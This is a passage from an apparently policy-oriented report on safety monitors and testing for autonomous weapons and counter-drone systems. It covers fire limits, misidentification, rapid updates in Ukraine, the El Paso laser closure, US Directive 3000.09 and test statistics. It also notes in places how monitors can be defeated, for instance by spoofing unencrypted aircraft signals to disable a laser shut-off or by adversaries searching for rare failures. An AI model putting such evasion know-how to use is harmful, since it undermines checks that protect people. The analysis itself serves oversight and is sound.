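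The limit on area is the hardest of the four to enforce. Nobody can recall a shell, so before firing the monitor has to check the rounds' whole path, including where they go if they miss. A forbidden sector around a friendly ship moves with the ship, and the monitor has to get the sector's position from a radar or data link that the enemy may jam. A guided missile can lock onto a different target after launch, as a Patriot interceptor did in April 2003. A monitor on the launcher can't prevent this, so the missile would need its own.

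These limits restrict the damage without making any single shot more likely to be right. If the monitor allows *N* shots and each has a probability *p* of being aimed at something friendly, then

expected wrongful shots ≤ N × p

With *N* = 4 shots and *p* = 0.05, the expected number is at most 0.2, and the actual number cannot exceed four. The monitor controls *N*, while *p* depends on how reliably the system identifies the target.

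### Why identity is different

An engineer could easily define a barrier for identity by setting *h* to 1 if the track is hostile and −1 if it is friendly, and allowing fire only when *h* is positive. But *h* is hard to determine because nothing on board measures hostility, so the monitor would have to infer it from the same radar track that the targeting software used. If jamming has created a false track, or a friendly jet looks like a missile, the monitor will repeat the targeting software's mistake and approve the shot, even if the monitor's code has no errors.

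A safety margin can compensate for an altimeter error of known size, such as 150 metres, but not for misidentifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile, because that error has no measurable size.

Research on driverless cars shows the same divide. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design in which a simple program uses a laser scanner to check for obstacles that the car's learned vision has missed. Engineers can prove that the program will detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. The proof doesn't cover what the obstacle is, and the program's only response is to stop the car. That is often enough for a car, which should stop for a pedestrian or a fallen refrigerator alike, but an air defence system has to shoot down a missile and spare an airliner.

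Stopping is also a backup that is usually safe for the car, whatever the obstacle is. Holding fire is safe if the approaching object is a friendly jet, but if it is a missile, holding fire may let it sink the ship. When the object is unidentified and ten seconds away, the weapon may have no action that is safe in both cases, and the Simplex argument fails without one.

The divide is less sharp for very fast targets. A warhead falling at 2,000 metres a second is faster than any crewed aircraft in service, so a minimum target speed alone can keep the weapon from targeting them, if the speed is measured correctly. But a subsonic cruise missile flies at about the same speed as an airliner, so no speed threshold can separate the two.

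### Independent sensors and transponders

A second sensor can help if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the radar software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile, and an infrared check makes the same mistake for one in 50. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about one aircraft in 5,000. But the errors may be linked, since a jet diving straight at the ship may look like a missile to both. If the infrared check is wrong in half the cases where the radar software is wrong, the combined error rate is one in 200, only a twofold improvement over the radar alone.

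Bansal and colleagues note that using different types of sensor reduces these shared failures. A radio jammer can't make a false target appear in an infrared camera, although a flare might. The X-62A's infrared pod tracked the T-38 by its heat, without radar. A similar infrared check could reject many false radar tracks, such as the one a Patriot battery fired at in 2003. It would be much less helpful for telling friend from enemy, because friendly jets also give off heat.

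Transponders bear directly on identity, and a program can check whether a reply's code is valid, so the monitor can enforce a rule never to fire at a track that has sent a valid encrypted reply. But the rule does not protect a friendly aircraft that fails to reply, like the RAF Tornado that a Patriot shot down. The monitor must also match each reply to the right track, and the rule could protect an enemy who has a captured transponder and current codes.

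A learned classifier might serve as a further check. Safety standards normally keep learned outputs away from the monitor because an error there could undermine the guarantee, but Bansal and colleagues work out conditions under which an exception is safe. A cautious design for a weapon would let the classifier block shots but never approve a shot that another rule forbids. Even a serious error by the classifier then couldn't cause an extra shot at a friendly aircraft, though it could still stop the weapon from shooting down a missile.

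### The cost of a false stop

The designers of Auto GCAS took false alarms seriously. They ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot who thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. A crew would have even more reason to turn off a monitor that had kept their weapon from firing during a missile attack.

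Each extra check makes false stops more common. If the radar software recognises 95 per cent of missiles and the infrared check confirms 90 per cent of those, the weapon will fire at only 85.5 per cent, and the share it wrongly ignores will rise from 5 to 14.5 per cent. An attacker can also target the check itself. If the monitor requires infrared confirmation, thick smoke could stop the weapon from firing at all.

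The owner could instead have the monitor stop a shot only when it has evidence that the target is friendly, such as a valid reply. The weapon could then still fire if a sensor were blinded, but friendly aircraft would lose some of their protection. When the sensors fail, no setting can keep the weapon able to fire without reducing that protection.

A rough calculation shows how much the right choice depends on who might be in the aircraft. Let *q* be the probability that an unidentified track is friendly. Suppose that a missile hit would kill 40 people on the ship and that firing halves the chance of a hit. If the friendly aircraft would be a jet with two people aboard, holding fire saves more lives on average only when

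2q > 20 × (1 − q)

which means that *q* must exceed 91 per cent. If it would be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the figure drops to 9 per cent. Counting lives is a crude way to make this decision, and it leaves out the law and the people the ship is protecting. But it shows why engineers can't find the correct threshold in the sensor data. Somebody has to decide which mistakes to risk.

Designers can make some of the monitor's interventions less disruptive. In the system that Bansal and colleagues propose, the monitor first sends back the limit that the learned software's proposed action would break. The software then proposes another action, and the backup takes over only if that one fails too. Similarly, when a shot would pass over a friendly ship, a weapon's software could propose waiting until the line of fire is clear or engaging a different missile first.

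The monitor could also hold fire briefly while another sensor checks the target. A missile flying at 300 metres a second travels 1.5 kilometres during a five-second delay. A long-range defence can often wait that long, but Phalanx opens fire when such a missile is only 12 seconds away.

Auto GCAS also has a setting that lets pilots accept smaller safety buffers when they need to fly low. A ship's captain could similarly require stronger evidence of hostility while friendly aircraft are returning, and relax the requirement when none are in the area. The monitor would enforce the captain's setting, but the captain would still have to know where the friendly aircraft were.

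## Counter-drone defences and rapid software updates

A safety monitor can stay the same while engineers rewrite the software it supervises, but only while its limits still suit the threat. In Ukraine the threat changes so often that a defender may have to change the limits too. Soldiers and engineers do most of this adaptation offline.

### Four years of drones and countermeasures

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, dates the main steps, partly from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The Shahed in the table is an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes.

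| Date | Change in the attack | Response by the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Commercial drones scout 8 to 10 km ahead | Large jammers on trucks |
| 2023 | Small strike drones that pilots steer by live video | Jammers of 1 to 30 kg, tuned to the drones' frequencies |
| 2023 | Regular night raids by Shaheds | Thousands of microphones that guide machine-gun teams |
| 2024 | Fibre-optic control | Barbed-wire barriers that cut the cable, and detection by sound and camera |
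| 2024 | Decoys that look like Shaheds on radar | Software that combines sound, heat and radar |
| 2025 | Wider use of onboard guidance for the last few hundred metres | Interceptor drones and other physical defences |
| Summer 2025 | Jet-powered Shaheds | Faster interceptor drones |
| Autumn 2025 | Rear-view cameras on Shaheds, to spot interceptors | Still developing |

Pilots first responded to jamming by changing frequency, and the jammers switched to the new frequencies. Drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable have no radio link to jam. With onboard guidance, the pilot picks a target and a small computer with a camera steers the drone on its final approach, where jamming or terrain often cuts the link.

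The pace of change has also increased. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, puts the service life of new battlefield technology at about seven months in 2022, three to four months in 2024 and four to six weeks by early 2025. Samuel Bendett, an analyst cited by CEPA, found that new drones and defences appeared every two weeks to three months. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles shrinking from years to weeks or even days. These figures measure different things, since a team can rewrite software in days and still need months to replace an airframe, but even the longest of these periods leaves little time for testing.

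### From the front line to the whole force

An update typically goes through four steps:

1. Units record the radio signals, sounds and images of new drones, and engineers take apart the wreckage.
2. Engineers add the new drone's signature to a library, or retrain the software that recognises drones.
3. They test the new version on recordings and in trials, sometimes in combat.
4. They release it to units in the field.

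Watling and Bronk (2024) point out in *Force Protection From UAS* that cheap microphones can pick up a drone, but a library of sounds and a program that can tell them apart are much harder to obtain. They also want every battalion to have an electronic warfare section that updates the protective equipment of smaller units.

Testing is the step most likely to be compromised when time is short. Showing that the violation rate is below about 1 per cent requires 300 trials without a violation, which takes 30 days at ten trials a day. If the enemy makes the version obsolete in four to six weeks, testing will take up most or all of its useful life.

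### Limits that lapse

In April 2024 Brave1, Ukraine's government-backed defence technology cluster, asked companies for interceptor drones that could hit targets flying at up to 150 km/h, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Suppose a defence system from that period had a rule never to fire at anything faster than 200 km/h. Testers could have shown that it would never fire at a fighter or jet airliner in normal flight, as long as it measured speed correctly.

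Russia then began using jet-powered Shaheds that fly at 240 to 500 km/h. It launched about 450 of them in June 2026 and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military figures in Mediafax's *Zelenski*. To engage them, the owner has to raise the speed limit to 500 km/h, which brings an airliner landing at 260 km/h within the rule. The update works as the engineers intended, but it removes the protection that the testers had established.

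Other assumptions can lapse in the same way:

- **Sound.** Engineers trained the microphone network on the noise of the Shahed's propeller engine. An error rate measured on that engine doesn't apply to a jet.
- **Radio.** A fibre-optic drone sends no radio signal, so silence on the control frequencies no longer means that the sky is clear.
- **Material.** By 2025 Russia was building both decoys and armed drones from foam and other polymers, which made material a poor way to tell them apart.

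A weapon's performance can also become inadequate when its targets get faster. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h can close a 2 km gap on a Shahed flying at 180 km/h in a minute, but it cannot catch up from behind with a jet drone flying at 400 km/h. By late August 2026, Ukraine was testing four interceptor designs against jet drones, according to RMF24's *Ukraina ma nową broń na rosyjskie drony. Wołodymyr Zełenski ujawnia*. One later shot down a jet Shahed in a test, although President Zelensky said its controls still needed work.

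Engineers may also weaken a limit by accident. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a safety feature without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one of 52 weekly updates does so is

1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41

Rapid software updates cause version drift, a growing gap between the version of a counter-drone system that testers examined and the one in service. US policy requires new tests after some changes to an autonomous weapon, but the pace of updates may leave too little time to do them.

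Computers can save some of that time by replaying recordings of friendly aircraft through each new version overnight, which catches old mistakes that have returned. But the recordings have to include the friendly drones now in service, and Ukraine's drones change about as fast as Russia's. Watling and Bronk add that a drone's type and flight path are poor guides to its purpose, because many models look alike and can carry different equipment. Friendly and hostile drones also share the same airspace, so a recogniser just retrained on a new Russian model could easily misidentify a new Ukrainian drone as that model.

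### One update, every unit

If 1,000 defensive units each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, and the faults are independent, about ten units will fail and the other 990 can cover for them. If the fault comes instead from a shared update that has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, the average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 units fail together, and otherwise none do.

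On 1 February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. This reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). The block was deliberate, but a faulty software update could cut off a force just as widely. Ukraine also has at least one shared system, a remote control that more than ten manufacturers have built into their interceptor drones, according to *Technology for autonomous interception of Shahed drones created in Ukraine* (Levytska, 2026).

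The usual precaution is to release an update to a few units first. Suppose 20 units try it for one night and fire five times each. A fault that spoils one engagement in 50 will appear at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

A fault that causes an attack on a friendly aircraft once in 5,000 engagements has only a 2 per cent chance of appearing during the first stage of a staged release. The release is therefore unlikely to reveal an update that makes the weapon occasionally dangerous, although it is good at finding one that makes the weapon miss. It also leaves the other 980 units for another night with software that the enemy may already know how to defeat. Keeping the previous version ready to reinstall makes an early release less risky, as long as somebody notices the fault.

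### Towards firing without approval

The main argument for automating the decision to fire is the number of drones. Russia launched more than 41,500 Shaheds in the first seven months of 2026, or almost 200 a day. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who leads the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, predicts in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (August 2025) that swarms will soon overwhelm current defences. He wants systems that can identify a threat, choose a weapon and destroy the target without involving a person, and says, "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to."

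Gainey said autonomy must be accurate and trustworthy, and he emphasised adding sensors, intelligence and people more than autonomy alone. His argument is strong for a large raid on a military base but weaker for a single drone, which a person often has time to examine.

The article's example of growing autonomy on land is the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), a vehicle-mounted US Marine Corps system. It has radar, cameras and a jammer, and can carry Stinger missiles and a 30 mm gun. In March 2025 the company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous and add a small interceptor drone. MADIS can track targets much faster than a person, but the article does not report that it fires without approval.

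In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced an interceptor system that automates 95 per cent of the process from launch to the destruction of a Shahed drone. The system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region less than a year after its makers began moving it from prototype to combat use.

The remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to attack. The operator sees the target moving, selects it and gives the order. The drone then flies towards it, identifies the object and locks on by itself. A human is therefore in the loop at launch, but approves only the target on the screen. If a friendly drone is nearby when the interceptor arrives, the software has to distinguish it from the target. Fedorov did not explain whether the operator can still call off the attack at that point. The Patriot interceptor that hit an American jet in April 2003 also locked on after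 launch.

### A laser near El Paso airport

Late on 10 February 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace within ten miles of El Paso International Airport in Texas, up to 18,000 feet. The order was to last ten days, but the agency lifted it after about eight hours. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) cites several sources who said that the Pentagon wanted to use a laser there before it had agreed safety measures with the FAA. The two agencies were due to discuss those measures on 20 February. The airport handles about 100 flights a day, and the closure forced medical flights to divert to another city.

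The government said it had acted against a Mexican drug cartel's drone. But an unnamed official told NPR that Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, had used the Pentagon's laser on what now appeared to be a party balloon (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also reports that the agency shot down balloons, but according to Fortune (2026) it hit nothing. The airspace closure and the poor coordination are well established, but the target is less certain. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez was still asking for an official report (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, 2026).

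About two weeks after the closure, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to the border agency, which had launched it without telling the military task force on the border. As in the *Gettysburg* case, people decided to fire without information they needed, which was held elsewhere.

Time pressure was probably not the main problem. A small drone flying at 15 metres a second takes about a minute to cover one kilometre, which is long enough for the crew to call another agency if the line works and someone answers.

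### Why a ship's limits fail near an airport

A ship's gun such as Phalanx can treat any fast inbound object as hostile because the ship's captain can clear the surrounding sea and sky. The same rule would be unsafe near an airport, where most fast inbound objects are airliners.

| Limit at sea | Problem near an airport | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only at fast objects coming closer | Landing aircraft qualify, while many hostile drones are too slow | Identification from several independent sources |
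| Keep friendly aircraft away | This closes the airport | A small zone where civilian drones may not fly |
| Never fire into the ship's own structure | Shots or falling wreckage can hit aircraft, people and homes | A cut-out that checks what lies beyond the target |
| Captain switches on automatic mode | Several agencies share the airspace | Conditions for firing that they agree in advance |

A laser drops no shells on the ground, but a beam that misses its target keeps going. To hit a drone 1.5 km away and 120 metres up, a ground-based laser must point about 4.6 degrees above the horizontal. Ten kilometres out, the beam is 800 metres high, an altitude that airliners pass through as they come in to land. The harm it could do there depends on its power and how much it has spread.

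In March 2026 officials tested the Army's AMP-HEL laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The laser has an automatic shut-off that blocks firing when it detects an aircraft's signal. When testers flew aircraft behind simulated targets, the shut-off stopped the laser from firing. It also reacted to an unrelated airliner heading for Albuquerque, miles away, which puzzled the testers at first. They also fired the laser for several seconds at part of an old Boeing 767 from the laser's maximum effective range, and defence officials reported no damage.

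The shut-off is a better limit than a speed rule because it doesn't depend on what the target is, so engineers can update the drone recogniser without weakening the shut-off. But it protects only aircraft whose signals it can receive. Balloons don't send any. The shut-off could have saved the border agency's drone only if that drone had broadcast a signal that the laser recognised. Civil aircraft signals are unencrypted, so an attacker could broadcast a false one to disable the laser. That risk may be acceptable when the attacker's drone is only watching the border, but not when it carries a bomb.

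On 10 April the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced that the laser, with its safety controls, posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. Their agreement allows use under conditions set in advance and requires the agencies to share information, according to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026). The agencies have not released the agreement's text, so outsiders can't check the conditions.

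The military then used the laser more often. Soldiers shot down three drones on the nights of 25 and 26 August. According to the military's statement on DVIDS, the soldiers judged the drones hostile because they were directly supporting activities that threatened US personnel. That judgement depends on what people on the ground are doing, which radar can't measure. By early September the military had counted 11 drones destroyed in less than two weeks and a 75 per cent drop in drone activity, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. The drop might not last if smugglers change their routes or their drones.

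In October the government restricted drone flights below 400 feet within 1.15 miles of the border, according to *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions* (Gallegos, 2026). The restricted area works like a captain's cleared zone, but it is much smaller and leaves airliners free to fly. A drone inside it is now more likely to be a smuggler's, though it could still belong to a hobbyist who missed the announcement or to another government agency.

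Ukraine's automated interceptors operate under an even broader restriction, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in February 2022. An interceptor over Kharkiv may still hit something by mistake, but it is very unlikely to hit an airliner. That protection will end when civil flights resume, even if the software hasn't changed.

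## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The border laser, the Phalanx gun and the Air Force's uncrewed jets all fall under one US policy, Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not mines or cyber weapons. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

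In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive, with a deadline in early September. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

### Human judgement and senior review

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. For example, a captain who makes sure the sea around a warship is clear before switching its Phalanx gun to automatic has exercised judgment, even though the gun then picks its own targets.

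The directive does not require a human in the loop, though Pentagon officials sometimes describe it as if it did. One official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, like the ICRC's, assumes that nobody approves each target. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI would start actions while people monitor it. The directive would allow that too, if the weapon passed the necessary reviews.

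The main review takes place twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place and all three must approve it again. They check, among other things, that:

- the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target;
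- testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action;
- trained operators can understand the displays and switch functions off;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. In Ukraine, countermeasures change within weeks, so under a strict reading a counter-drone weapon could need new approval from the same officials several times a year.

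Nobody outside the government can tell how often these reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Developers may be avoiding designs that need a review, or the reviews may be secret.

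### The exemption for defensive weapons

Most of the defences in service would skip the senior review anyway. The directive exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it, and its design lets that person end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
- It selects and engages only materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
- Its purpose is local defence against attacks that leave very little time or that try to saturate the defence.
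- It protects a fixed site with people in it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard.

The exemption includes networked defence, so the weapon can be some distance from what it protects. A separate clause exempts supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel. This clause does not mention sudden or saturating attacks, so in that respect it is broader than the one for defending people. Two more clauses exempt semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator selects, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

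The table applies these clauses to some of the weapons discussed earlier.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defending its own ship | No | Supervised defence of a crewed platform |
| Patriot on automatic, defending an air base | Probably not | Supervised defence of a site with people |
| Jammer that disables drones by itself | Probably not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
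| Uncrewed jet that hunts enemy aircraft by itself | Yes | It attacks instead of defending a site or vehicle |
| Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors on automatic | Unclear | The directive doesn't define "local defense" |

The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt weapon still needs testing and a legal review, and officials must record why it qualifies before formal development and again before it enters service.

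The main argument for the exemption is that a review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could delay urgent software updates. If a new missile appears that a ship's gun can't stop, the crew need new software quickly. The navy also has decades of experience with such guns, which fire at nearby threats that are about to kill the people aboard. A captain can often keep friendly forces out of the few kilometres around the ship.

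These reasons become weaker as a weapon's range grows. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were doing the kind of job the exemption covers. The limit to materiel would not have protected the jets, because the text makes no exception for equipment with people inside. The condition on supervision is also easier to meet on paper than in practice. When the Taiwanese frigate shot down a civilian jet in 1994, nobody was at the panel with the stop button.

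The exemption also depends on what the weapon is for, not on how much it adapts. A gun with fixed rules and one with a neural network that learns during battle would get the same treatment if both defended the same ship. A large change to the algorithm can trigger a new senior review for an approved weapon, but not for an exempt one that keeps its defensive role. Testing is therefore the main safeguard for an adaptive defence.

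### Time, area and retesting

Under the directive, testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of a failure, so a developer can't excuse a wrongful shot by saying the enemy caused it. But "practicable" leaves room for argument about which countermeasures an enemy could really use.

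A weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A runtime monitor needs only a clock and a reliable position to enforce much of this requirement, though it can stop a gun's engagement only by preventing further shots.

After the first operational tests, any further change to the system must go through appropriate testing to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers must also look for new operating states, meaning the system's status at a given moment, such as searching or firing automatically. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to how the system can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon. For example, adding a sixth state to a weapon with five raises the number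 of possible moves between states from 20 to 30.

The rule covers any change, including those made by machine learning, although the text doesn't mention them. It works well enough for offline retraining, but nobody can retest a weapon that learns during a mission. The weapon's owner could still comply by deciding in advance what the learning may change and testing every permitted change, as with a radar's list of approved waveforms. It is hard to see how a weapon whose learning has no such limits could comply.

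The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI using new data. This is sensible against an enemy who adapts, but every quick change means more retesting.

### How many clean tests are enough?

The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". It requires only that the risk of unintended engagements fall to "acceptable levels", and the research chief oversees how thresholds are set. A threshold could be, for example, one unintended engagement in 1,000.

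If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

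Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,750 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

Even a very reliable weapon may not pass. One that fails once in 10,000 engagements has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. To have a 95 per cent chance of completing the trials with no failures, a weapon would have to be nearly 60 times as reliable as the standard requires.

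At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. Each test of the interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles costs $200 million or more, so 3,000 would cost at least $600 billion. Those interceptors have had about twenty tests. Even if all had succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 14 per cent.

Trials are rarely independent, either. Tests on the same day share the weather, the crew and the radar's calibration. For groups of *m* trials whose results have a correlation of *r*, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is

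n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 100 trials are run on each of 30 days and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then roughly 1 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent trials would give.

### Why the sum fails for an adaptive contest

The rule of 3/n also assumes that every trial tests the same weapon. Suppose engineers release new software each week and testers run 70 trials on each version. After 43 weeks they have about 3,000 trials without a failure, but these limit only the average failure rate across the 43 versions. The version now in service has had only 70 trials, so its failure rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. The older trials still have some value if the update was small, but engineers have to justify relying on them by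 explaining what they changed.

The assumption about the enemy is a bigger problem. If a dangerous weakness appears in one of every 10,000 test conditions, 3,000 trials have a 74 per cent chance of missing it, but an enemy can search for it, as KataGo's attackers did.

More trials of the same kind won't solve this, because the test needs a larger sample of attackers, not of engagements. If ten independent teams each try to defeat a weapon and all fail, the same formula gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on the share of similar teams that could succeed. Showing that fewer than one team in 1,000 could succeed would take about 3,000 teams, and a hostile state may have more skill and money than any of them.

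Engineers can therefore meet the directive's demand only in part. They can often show that a limit on time, area or the number of shots will hold whatever the enemy does. For the choice of target, they can show only that the weapon withstood the countermeasures people tried, which may be enough to trust it next month but not for its whole life.

### Simulation, red teams and staged release

Simulation supplies the large numbers that a test range can't. Patriot's friendly-fire losses in 2003 corresponded to about one error per million observations of friendly aircraft. Demonstrating a rate that low would take three million clean observations, and only recordings and simulations could provide so many. But if the simulated weapon behaves like the real one whenever conditions are the same, then

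real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + D

where *D* is the total variation distance between simulated and real conditions. If *D* is 0.02, ten million perfect runs still leave room for a real failure rate of 2 per cent. Some live trials are needed to check the simulation, and they can't reveal how it differs from a countermeasure that nobody has seen.

A red team plays the enemy and looks for ways to defeat the weapon. It searches for the worst case, so it can find a weakness in days that random trials would miss for years. If it finds none, the evidence is less clear, because the team may have been unskilled or short of time. Using a new team is more useful than bringing back the last one, since the engineers have already trained the weapon against the old team's methods.

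Staged release brings in the real enemy, which no simulation or red team fully imitates. It also lets the owner match the weapon's permission to the evidence. If *n* trials were clean, the expected number of failures in the next *m* engagements is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about

3m / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an owner who will accept an expected 0.1 failures can allow 100 engagements before reviewing the evidence again. This still assumes that the enemy does not change methods during those engagements, but a low cap limits the damage if it does.

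The Pentagon wants to rely more on evidence from combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter from two leaders of Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. They write that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the military expands. Such evidence is good for finding weapons that hit their targets, but not for ruling out rare accidents. If 20 competing systems each attack something friendly in 1 per cent of engagements, about 12 of them will complete 50 engagements each without doing so.

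### Cuts to the test office

The directive gives much of the oversight of testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office Congress created in 1983 to be independent of the people who buy weapons. The office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and for collecting data once they are in service. It also directs the extra tests done after a weapon enters a new operating state.

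On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. It also justifies the cuts by their expected savings of more than $300 million a year.

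The size of the cut depends on which earlier staffing figure is used. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives the earlier staff as 94, including 82 civilians. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 126 authorised civilian posts, some of which may have been vacant.

Democrats in Congress objected. In October 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the weakening of the office "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). A longer letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), draws on a GAO audit from June 2026. The auditors found that:

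- the number of weapon programmes the office oversees had fallen from 265 to 173;
- some staff had taken on programmes in fields they didn't know;
- staff had no access to a central store of test data for about two months;
- the cuts raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

The letter says that as of May 2026 the department had not justified the reorganisation or given Congress the legally required analysis of its effects. It also says that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

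Political opponents of Hegseth wrote the letter, but its strongest points come from the auditors. Hegseth's argument about delay also has some force, since a defence that arrives too late protects nobody. Still, it seems unlikely that the office's work on adaptive weapons was redundant. A weapon that drops off the office's list must still undergo testing under the directive, but the service that wants the weapon will do more of the checking. Every software update also adds to the work, so frequent updates call for more testers.

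Monitoring after release has similar problems. The directive relies on the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service.

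Hegseth has also shortened the approval process for counter-drone systems. A memo he signed on 28 September 2026 stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable for stable hardware, but when software changes every week, someone has to establish that it is still the same system before a review is skipped.

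### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. It said current models were not reliable enough and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. In June an official said in a statement carried by NDTV that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

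Anthropic's argument about reliability is consistent with the arithmetic above. No public record shows thousands of clean trials of such a model choosing targets, let alone trials against an enemy trying to deceive it. The Pentagon can reply that its directive already requires testing before any such weapon enters service, so a supplier's ban would matter only if the military ignored its rules or set too low a standard. The two sides therefore disagree more about who should judge reliability than about whether it matters. The supplier knows more about the model, while the military knows more about the weapon and its planned use.

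Trump's June 2026 order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, gives that decision to the government. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, which many people see as a response to Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss this requirement in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The order also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable a military AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unapproved modification is useful for reliability, whatever one thinks of the rest. If a supplier could change a model overnight, tests of the old version might no longer apply, and the crew wouldn't know.

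### The overdue revision
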